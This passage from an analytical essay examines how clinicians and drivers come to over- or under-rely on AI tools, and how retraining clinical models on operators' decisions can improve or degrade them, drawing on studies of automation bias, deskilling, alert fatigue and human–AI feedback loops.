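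For predictions, the equivalent is to withhold some warnings at random. The program still records its prediction, but the staff don't see it, so the hospital can find out what happens without a response. This is the most direct way to measure the program's accuracy, but also the hardest to defend ethically. In the example above, withholding a tenth of the warnings would affect 17 patients. Eight of them would deteriorate, and treatment would have prevented six of those cases. With so few patients, the hospital could estimate the share of correct warnings only to within about 24 percentage points.

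Withholding warnings is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help. Once there is good evidence that they do, the hospital could instead randomly assign patients to the old or new version of the program. That would show which version led to better results without leaving anyone unprotected, though it wouldn't measure how accurate either version was.

*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) proposes tagging the records that a model has influenced. When a clinician uses an AI suggestion, the system tags the record with the model's version, its confidence, and whether the clinician changed the suggestion. If tagged records exceed a set share of the training data, retraining stops until someone investigates. Stummer suggests 15% as a starting point, but has not tested the idea and knows of no hospital that uses it. The tagging would have to work with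 existing record systems, and clinicians might see it as surveillance.

The 15% limit would stop the scan reader's retraining immediately. Even the careful reader adopts 66% of its marks, and the reliant reader adopts about 95%. To stay under the limit with the careful reader, the hospital would need at least 77% of the training scans to be ones read without the model. Leaving out the tagged records wouldn't work either, because the remaining scans would all be ones on which the reader had rejected the mark. Tagging still helps identify suspect labels, but the developer also needs labels from unaided readers.

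A frozen monitor is a model that runs in the background and never changes. The hospital could keep version 3 running after it adopted version 4, without showing its marks to anyone. If readers agreed more and more with version 4 but no more than before with the hidden model, they might be relying on version 4 too much. If they agreed more with both, they might be getting better. The monitor costs little to run, but when its marks differ from the readers', it can't show which are correct. It may also share version 4's mistakes, and it will become less useful as scanners and patients change.

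If monitoring reveals a problem, the manufacturer can return to an earlier version. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) discusses software that outlines organs and tumours and learns from doctors' corrections. It argues that being able to reverse changes is more important than making them quickly. One mistaken correction can affect more than the area the doctor edited, so the developer needs a way to undo it.

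Rollback restores only the model. In the earlier worked example, going back to the more accurate version would restore the reliant team's accuracy, but the reader would still miss most of the model's errors, so the next bad update would do just as much damage. The developer would also have to remove the labels that readers created with the bad version, which is possible only if someone recorded which version the readers were using.

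### Good records and bad results

A manufacturer could follow its plan exactly, testing every version, keeping every record and updating every user manual, and still miss that patients were doing worse because it was measuring the wrong thing. A certificate might then even be worse than none, since a hospital that saw the manufacturer pass every inspection would have less reason to look for problems itself. Process certificates are particularly likely to miss harm because an inspector can check documents in a day, while missed cancers take years to appear.

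Defenders of process certification can answer that a good process has to include limits on harm to patients, and that crossing a limit should stop the system automatically. In the hospital example, the number of patients who deteriorated rose from 40 to 100 while the program's apparent accuracy improved. A limit of 60 would have triggered a stop. The certificate would need to name the limit, the person who must act and the deadline. The FDA's guidance on change plans has a similar rule for versions that fail their tests before release, but it sets no general limit on harm that would stop a version already in use.

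I think that answer is right in principle, but such limits are hard to set for rare harms.

A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 interval cancers. If it stopped using the tool whenever it saw 27 or more in a year, it would stop needlessly in about 3% of years, but would notice a 50% increase only about half the time, and perhaps two years late. Ten such hospitals together would expect 180, and a rise to 270 would be unmistakable, but the total could hide a serious problem at one hospital. Each hospital would therefore also need a faster signal, such as how often its readers catch planted errors.

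The hospital must also be able to manage without the tool. A hospital that had reduced its staff to match the lower workload seen in the MASAI trial couldn't return to double reading immediately. It would have to delay screening or keep using a tool that had crossed its safety limit, so a certificate that includes a halt should require enough radiologists to resume double reading.

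## Do operators catch the model's errors, and for how long?

A return to double reading works only if radiologists can still find cancers without the tool. While the tool is in use, they also have to notice its mistakes. Certifying operators is therefore justified only if they catch a high share of the tool's errors at first and still do after months of working with it.

Researchers have mostly measured how often operators catch a model's errors in experiments lasting a session or two, using invented advice or stored cases. Studies of people at work run longer but measure other things, such as whether drivers watch the road, how many growths doctors find without AI, or how often prescribers dismiss an alert. The evidence on how long operators keep catching errors is therefore mostly indirect.

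### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. In fact the researchers had made the suggestions up. Each rating was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

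| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a catch rate. The very experienced readers caught about the same share of the model's errors as the careful reader in the earlier worked example, who caught 42%, and the inexperienced readers caught less than half as many. Over the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time. They would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion, even though the suggestions were deliberately bad. The very experienced readers scored about 71%, so even their judgement added almost nothing.

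These numbers don't transfer directly to a clinic. The middle column shows readers with good advice rather than readers working alone, so part of the gap comes from the help that good advice gave them. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and it is hard to say how that affected the result. Readers who saw a bad suggestion every few cases had a chance to grow suspicious, which users of a good tool rarely get. But no patient depended on the ratings, and radiologists might check more carefully when one does.

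A smaller experiment used a commercial product and its real mistakes. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

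Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the spots it falsely marked in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only 7. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The software also helped the inexperienced readers find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an alarm they didn't believe, because ignoring it carried a legal risk. A planted-error test would record that as accepting a wrong mark, but teaching them to be more sceptical wouldn't change what they did. Many of the nine also assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to find everything, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed.

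An eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews suggests that this assumption is dangerous. Ten readers from England's breast screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. In the earlier formula, h0 was about 71% and the catch rate 39%, as expected if readers accepted the AI's "clear" on roughly 45% of those cases. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set. But the experiment has the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues' figures lack, and it concerns omissions, which a screening hospital has most reason to fear.

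How much experience protects operators from a model's errors varies a great deal. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents were given 15 written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents early in their training recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. On the cases that were cancer, the early residents' rate fell from 92% to 48%.

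The wrong estimates in that simulation were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents read a description of the images instead of the images. A resident who knows what the description implies can see at once that such an estimate doesn't fit. Sánchez suggests that advice does less harm when the clinician can check it easily, for instance by looking at the spot the software has marked. This would help explain why experts resisted false aneurysm alarms but often accepted a wrong BI-RADS category, which doesn't direct them to a specific spot, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

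### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

Training is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all already completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

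The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with errors.

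Those averages include three cases where both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points per case on the other three. The trial shows that a hospital can't treat a certificate from such a course as evidence that a physician will catch a high share of the model's errors. The course may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group and untrained physicians might have done worse.

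Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that wrong information from any source, such as a referral letter or a colleague, would have this effect. If so, the trial measured how people respond to bad advice, and calling the result automation bias attributes it to the machine without evidence.

A trial could settle whether people defer more to machines than to other people. Two groups would get the same wrong diagnosis, one told that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from a senior colleague, while a third group would get no advice. If the AI group did worse than the colleague group, people would be deferring more to machines. If the two did equally badly, and both did worse than the group without advice, the objection would be right that people defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person.

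Sánchez describes an experiment that makes part of this comparison. Physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. This supports the objection, at least for advice given once by a stranger. It is weaker evidence about an adviser whom people have used for a year and found to be right nearly every time.

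For a hospital, the objection changes the remedy more than the size of the problem. If people are bad at resisting confident advice in general, a course on the weaknesses of AI may be aimed at the wrong thing. But patients are harmed either way, and a scan-reading tool can do more damage than a mistaken colleague because it shows the same wrong mark to everyone who reads the scan, including the second reader who is supposed to catch the first one's mistake.

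### Warnings and explanations

Warnings are cheaper than courses. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease from images of tissue. Each sample had dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the correct diagnosis. The task was easy enough for people to do well without help. They classified 60 samples with suggestions from an AI system that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, then 25 more without the AI.

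In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that the system was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements are equivalent, but the students who heard about errors followed fewer of the bad suggestions and repeated fewer of the system's mistakes once they were working alone. In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped.

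The third experiment, with 243 participants, added a group that never had the AI. People who received both the warning and the AI's suggestions still made more errors than this group. So a warning lowers r0, the rate at which people adopt wrong advice, but not to near zero.

This is a little more encouraging for the EU's awareness rule than the earlier evidence. However, the participants weren't clinicians, and they read the warning shortly before the task. A radiologist would see the same warning every morning for years, and the experiments can't show whether it would keep working. Hospitals' experience with repeated alerts, described below, gives some reason to doubt that it would.

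The earlier formula held the reader's own skill, h0, fixed while reliance changed, but the tendency to repeat the AI's mistakes after it is removed suggests that h0 may change too. If people also learn a tool's errors by working with it, h0 falls, and they become worse at catching the mistakes that tool makes.

Another common proposal is to have the software explain its reasoning, but the results are mixed. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, others in which they increased it, and a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations worked out after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make operators less likely to catch the error.

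### A month with a car that steers itself

Change over time is easier to see in drivers. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT, 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot or a similar system drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month on their ordinary trips.

Autopilot at that time monitored the driver's attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. If the sensor didn't detect the driver's hands for a short while, the screen showed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or turning a dial. If the driver did nothing, the warnings became louder and more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

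IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

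Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers also cleared the reminders about half a second faster after the first week. But around the reminders, they spent more time looking away from the road, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. After a reminder stopped, they took their hands off again sooner than they had at first.

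These drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them, but a regulator who tracked only escalations would have concluded that they were becoming more careful. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, also concludes that a stricter system could teach people better habits, since they learn a system's limits so quickly.

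The effect on safety is uncertain. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, and these drivers may have swapped a few long lapses for many short ones. The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether anyone would have caught a mistake by Autopilot. But it observed real driving, and the drivers' behaviour changed substantially within four weeks while they used a safeguard meant to keep them attentive.

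In a companion study, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo with a similar system for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by version. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with the system on than with it off. Drivers with the two earlier versions became more distracted in the second half of the month. Drivers with the latest version, which had improved attention reminders, were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

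IIHS could not tell whether the software update or the drivers made the difference, because the researchers had also changed whom they recruited, and by the end they were enrolling only people who drove a lot on highways. Any study of co-adaptation will have this problem if it lasts long enough for the manufacturer to release a new version.

### Finding growths after the AI is switched off

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned that over-reliance on AI would erode their skills. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The standard measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that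 find at least one adenoma. Software can now mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started to use such software. They looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. As Sánchez summarises the results, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of about a fifth. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, whether an examination used the AI depended on its date, so the doctors were not saving the software for difficult patients.

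If a reader's skill on scans that the model gets wrong fell by the same proportion, the careful reader's catch rate in the worked example would drop from 42% to about 33%, even with no change in how often the reader accepted the tool's marks. The hospital would also have less skilled readers to rely on if it switched the tool off.

Several critics doubt that AI caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier or more tired doctors might miss more growths. Osmani also asks whether someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether the doctors had merely changed their habits.

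One more result points towards some other cause. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% in examinations with the AI, lower than the same doctors achieved before they had it. Randomised trials have generally found that the software raises detection. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else, such as patient mix or workload, had lowered detection both with and without the AI.

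Two other studies found no decline:

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations compared | 1,443 without AI | 5,013 before, during and after AI | 4,712, half with AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | In the same months as they used it elsewhere | After the researchers had removed it | In the same years as colleagues' rooms had it |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | Did not decline over three years |

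The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI software. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group had clearly gained or lost skill after it was removed.

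Pedersen and colleagues think the loss in Poland may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Japanese study fits this less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that put the software in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and detection in the other rooms held up throughout. However, the doctors may have improved with three years of practice, which could hide a loss caused by the software. Practice could also hide a loss among the less experienced Norwegians, who had about a year and a half more of it by the last phase.

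The Norwegian finding of no change is also less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23% up to a rise to about 31%, so it doesn't rule out a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. By the researchers' count, six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, and five found more. A hospital that certified its doctors as a group would miss these individual differences, although some of them are surely due to chance.

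*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), offers a different reading of the Polish figures. When a tool takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to others, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. This becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it will need when the tool is missing or wrong. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it.

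In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials. They mention psychological nudges, and techniques that force people to think before they accept advice, as possible ways to keep doctors alert. They also point out that existing trials may make AI look better than it is. If doctors in a trial work both with and without AI, and using it makes them less attentive without it, the comparison group will do worse than it should. This could have happened in the MASAI trial, though there is no evidence that it did.

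### Learning to ignore the tool

People can also rely on a model too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The researchers didn't measure why access to GPT-4 helped so little, but they suggest that some physicians asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

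In hospitals, the longest records of people ignoring computers come from prescribing software. The software shows an alert when a doctor orders a drug that the patient may be allergic to or that may react badly with another drug, and the doctor can usually override it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, reports that doctors at two large US medical centres overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, so the share they accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. For drug interaction alerts, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a median override rate of 87%, with a range from 49% to 96%.

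This is usually called alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separate two possible mechanisms in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Doctors may be overloaded by too many alerts at once, or they may have become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. The distinction matters for a guarantee because overload should ease as soon as the hospital removes some alerts, while desensitised doctors might keep ignoring the ones that remain.

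Some evidence fits the overload explanation. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. At that rate, a doctor who accepted half of alerts that appeared alone would accept about 35% when there were two and 25% when there were three. The same research found that acceptance fell as the share of repeated alerts rose, so desensitisation may also play a part.

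Operators' responses to alerts can stay stable for years. One hospital system used an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows that clinicians overrode 40% of these alerts in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024, with no significant trend. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% otherwise. They also overrode fewer alerts for the patients who broke the drugs down most slowly, who were at greater risk. Clinicians seem to have weighed each alert against what they knew about the patient, although the figures don't show whether the patients came to harm.

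*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that clinicians overrode a blood pressure alert for kidney patients 59.6% of the time. In nearly nine out of ten of those overrides, the reason they chose from a list was that they would first measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Choosing a reason doesn't prove that they followed through, but a monitor that counted only overrides would not distinguish a doctor who rechecks the blood pressure from one who never read the alert.

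Many alerts deserve to be ignored. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that reviewers at one medical centre later judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant. It is harder to say whether clinicians should ignore alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

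About seven in eight sepsis alerts were false, but checking them could still be worthwhile. If each check takes five minutes, staff would spend about 42 minutes for each real case they found. That is a good use of time if they would otherwise have missed the case, and a poor one if they were already treating the patient. Staff can learn from experience on the ward that most alerts are false, but they can't easily learn about the two-thirds of cases with no alert, because nothing on the screen connects those patients to the program. Operators deciding how far to trust a tool may therefore judge its false alarms well but badly misjudge how many cases it misses.

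People who get used to ignoring false alerts may also ignore real ones, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns. A review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found that alerts had mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies. Staff came to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and in some hospitals they switched the alarms off.

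A hospital can make alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compares three levels of alert at one hospital. Simple reminders stopped about 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and mandatory alerts stopped 96.9%. Pharmacists reserve the mandatory level for the most serious problems, so doctors may have had better reasons to comply. Firmer enforcement also gives doctors less chance to reject an alert that is wrong. That makes sense when a drug would certainly harm the patient, but with a scan-reading tool that is wrong one time in ten, it would prevent radiologists from correcting the tool's errors.

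## Does retraining on operators' decisions bring the model closer to the truth?

When a developer retrains a model on operators' decisions, the next version learns from their corrections and also from the errors they let through. If radiologists fix more of the tool's marks than they spoil, the next version learns from better answers than the current one gives, and if they spoil more, it learns from worse ones. Over many rounds, even a small tendency in either direction could change the tool a great deal.

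### Two endings from one curve

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes the loop with a curve that shows how good the model is on the horizontal axis and how good people's decisions are when they use it on the vertical axis. Both axes measure quality against the ground truth, which the company training the model can't see. The company trains each new model to copy people's latest decisions. A model that copies them perfectly is as good as those decisions were.

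People's decisions are as good as the model's along the graph's diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, people improve on the model's answers, so the next version is better. Where it is below, people make the answers worse, and the next version is worse too. Retraining stops changing the model's quality where the curve crosses the diagonal.

An invented curve shows how much the starting point can matter:

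f(U) = U − 5(U − 0.5)(U − 0.7)(U − 0.9)

Here U is the model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and f(U) is the quality of the decisions people make with it. The two are equal when U is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. For a model of quality 0.75, f(U) is 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 × 0.05 × (−0.15), or about 0.759. People do slightly better than the model, so the next version improves to that quality. For a model of quality 0.65, the quality of people's decisions is about 0.641, so the next version is worse.

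| Retrainings | Model that starts at 0.75 | Model that starts at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.641 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| 10 | 0.878 | 0.522 |
| 15 | 0.898 | 0.502 |

If two hospitals bought these two models, their tools would start 10 percentage points apart and end up almost 40 points apart.

The slope of the curve at a crossing determines whether the model settles there. At 0.5 and 0.9 the slope is 0.6, so each retraining removes about 40% of the remaining distance. At 0.7 the slope is 1.2, so the distance grows by about 20% each time. A model at exactly 0.7 would stay there, but any small disturbance would move it further up or down with each retraining.

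Real training copies decisions imperfectly, so the new model may be worse than the decisions it learned from, or better if training averages out people's random errors. Near an unstable crossing, even a small decline can reverse the outcome. If every new model were one percentage point worse than the decisions, the model that started at 0.75 would fall to about 0.48 instead of rising towards 0.9.

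Sühr and colleagues prove that quality eventually settles if people never make the model's answers worse. They prove the same for people who never make the answers better. In both cases, quality can't keep rising or falling forever, because it has an upper and a lower limit and changes too small for the company to care about don't count. A hospital whose tool has stopped changing therefore can't conclude that the tool is good.

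### The curve for the scan readers

The formula for team accuracy in the earlier worked example also gives a curve of this kind. If the reader's reliance and skill stay fixed, the curve is a straight line that crosses the diagonal once, at this point:

stable accuracy = C/(1 − A + C)

C is the catch rate, and A is how often the reader decides correctly when the model's mark is right. For the careful reader, A is 95.5% and C is 42%, so the tool would settle at 90.3%. For the reliant reader, A is 99.25% and C is 6%, so it would settle at 88.9%.

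The two tools eventually reach nearly the same accuracy, but at very different speeds. If a bad update lowered the model's accuracy to 80%, four retrainings on the careful reader's decisions would bring it back to 89.5%, while four on the reliant reader's would bring it only to 82.2%.

Losing skill would do more lasting damage. If the careful reader's unaided accuracy fell by a fifth, as the detection rate did in the Polish colonoscopy study, h1 would drop to 0.68 and h0 to 0.48. The model would then settle at 77.8%, so retraining would make a model that started at 90% much worse.

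Even the 90.3% figure is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the reader can always judge 60% of the model's errors correctly without help. A model that has learned a reader's mistakes will tend to repeat them on the scans this reader finds hardest. If this lowered h0 from 60% to 30%, the careful reader's tool would settle at 82.4%.

A straight-line relationship between the model's quality before and after retraining can't produce both a good outcome and a bad one. Both are possible only if people's behaviour changes with the quality of the model, for example because they pick up a poor model's mistakes.

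### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

If readers have stopped changing the tool's answers at the two hospitals whose tools ended near 0.9 and 0.5, both hospitals have an override rate of zero. Managers would have had no warning in the earlier rounds either. The invented curve is symmetrical around 0.7, so in every round the gap between the model's quality and the readers' was the same size at both hospitals, and it never exceeded about 1.5 points. A manager could see that readers sometimes disagreed with the tool, but not whether the readers were right.

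Testing the tool on the stored decisions would be even more misleading. If each new version perfectly copied the previous round's decisions, it would score 100% throughout the decline.

A stable point requires only that the tool's marks and the reader's final marks be equally accurate, so the two can still disagree. At the stable point where the tool is 90.3% accurate, the careful reader would still override about 8% of marks, but half of those overrides would fix an error and half would create one. The reliant reader would override only 1.3% of marks at a stable point where the tool is slightly less accurate. The override rate therefore depends mostly on the reader's habits and is a poor measure of the tool's quality.

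A text-labelling experiment shows how agreement can raise a model's score without improving the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people online to label quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by a language model, while control groups saw none.

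The suggestions didn't save time, but people felt more confident and often accepted them, which moved the majority labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against these labels, its measured performance rose significantly. Its answers hadn't changed, so the higher score didn't reflect an improvement in the model. The themes were a matter of judgement, so the study can't show that the control group's labels were closer to the truth.

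Accepted recommendations can also mislead the training. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on the occasions when clinicians override it. It warns that a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking provides almost no information, yet the training would count each acceptance as an endorsement. The proposal also gives more weight to some clinicians' choices, which would strengthen any bias those clinicians share.

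Simple agreement is a particularly poor measure when most cases have the same answer. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which discusses AI in education, notes that percentage agreement often hides poor performance. If radiologists call back 2% of women, a tool that marked every scan "clear" would agree with them 98% of the time and find no cancer. Only labels made independently of the model can show whether people agree with a tool because it is right or because they have stopped questioning it.

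### Measuring a curve with knapsack problems

Sühr and colleagues tried to measure part of a real curve using the knapsack problem, a puzzle for which they could compute the best answer. Each of 18 items has a weight and a value, and the player tries to pack the most valuable selection without exceeding a weight limit. A selection's score is its value as a percentage of the best possible value. A knapsack filled at random scores about 60%.

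The researchers recruited 1,408 participants online in the UK and excluded 119 for reloading the page or using the back button, which left 1,289. Each person solved 10 problems, with three minutes for each. Some worked alone, and others saw the solution proposed by one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

People improved on the models that scored between 72% and 90%. With the weakest model they averaged 89.4%, about 17.5 points more than the model alone. With the 92% model the gain was only about half a point, which could easily be chance. If a company could train a model to copy people's answers perfectly, it could start with the 72% model, reach about 89% after one retraining, and settle near 92%.

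Most of the 17.5 points came from people solving the puzzle themselves, so the result supports retraining less strongly than it appears to. Participants who worked alone under the same payment scheme averaged 90.9%. The weakest model seems to have added nothing, and the best one raised scores by less than two points.

Some participants also ignored good advice and submitted the lower-value solution, even though the screen showed the values of both their own selection and the model's. As the models improved, participants followed the advice more often, but those who departed from it became more likely to do worse than it. Always choosing the better of the two solutions would have raised the curve and moved the stable point above 92%.

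Bonuses of 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% didn't improve average scores, which stayed between 88.6% and 90%, about the same as with no bonus. The study tested different bonuses only on people without a model, so the result doesn't show whether a bonus would make people check advice more carefully.

The researchers trained all six models on correct solutions rather than on the previous group's answers, because using those answers would have required running the experiments one after another. When they later trained models on participants' answers, the scores varied widely, which suggests that assuming perfect copying is optimistic. They also tested no model below 72%, where a decline might begin.

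The outcome also depends on how performance is measured. When only perfect solutions counted, people improved on even the best model, so there was no stable point in the range tested. A radiologist has a harder task than these participants because no screen shows the true value of a diagnosis.

### A bias that grew as it went round

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot ran part of the loop that had to be inferred in the knapsack study. They showed 50 people a series of 12-face groups, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

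The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the original answers.

Further tests showed how a small bias in the labels becomes a large one in the model. When the researchers changed 3% of the correct labels to "more sad", the network reproduced a bias of 3 points. They then used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". Because the faces now gave the network no useful information, it did best by giving the more common answer every time, so it called every group "more sad". Similarly, if radiologists clear 53% of a set of ambiguous scans, a model that picks the more likely label might clear all of them.

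Next, 50 new people did the task with the network's help. On their own, they called 50% of the groups "more sad". Then, for 300 groups, each person answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. By the last block of trials, they called 61% of the groups "more sad" even before seeing the network's answer.

The shift in first answers means that people can absorb a model's bias. Even if a hospital asks scan readers to commit to an answer before they see the tool's mark, those answers might still repeat the tool's earlier mistakes.

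People who learned from other people showed no such shift. The experiment also bears on the objection that physicians may defer to any confident advice, whether from a machine or a person. In this task, at least, the label "AI" made people defer more. When Glickman and Sharot showed people answers from other humans, people changed their minds in 11% of disagreements if they knew the source, but in 32% if they thought it was an AI. With the network's answers, the figures were 17% when people thought the answers came from a human and 33% when they knew they came from an AI.

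In another experiment, an accurate algorithm had the opposite effect. People estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and working with the algorithm made their own estimates more accurate. A biased algorithm influenced them just as much, but they believed it had influenced them less.

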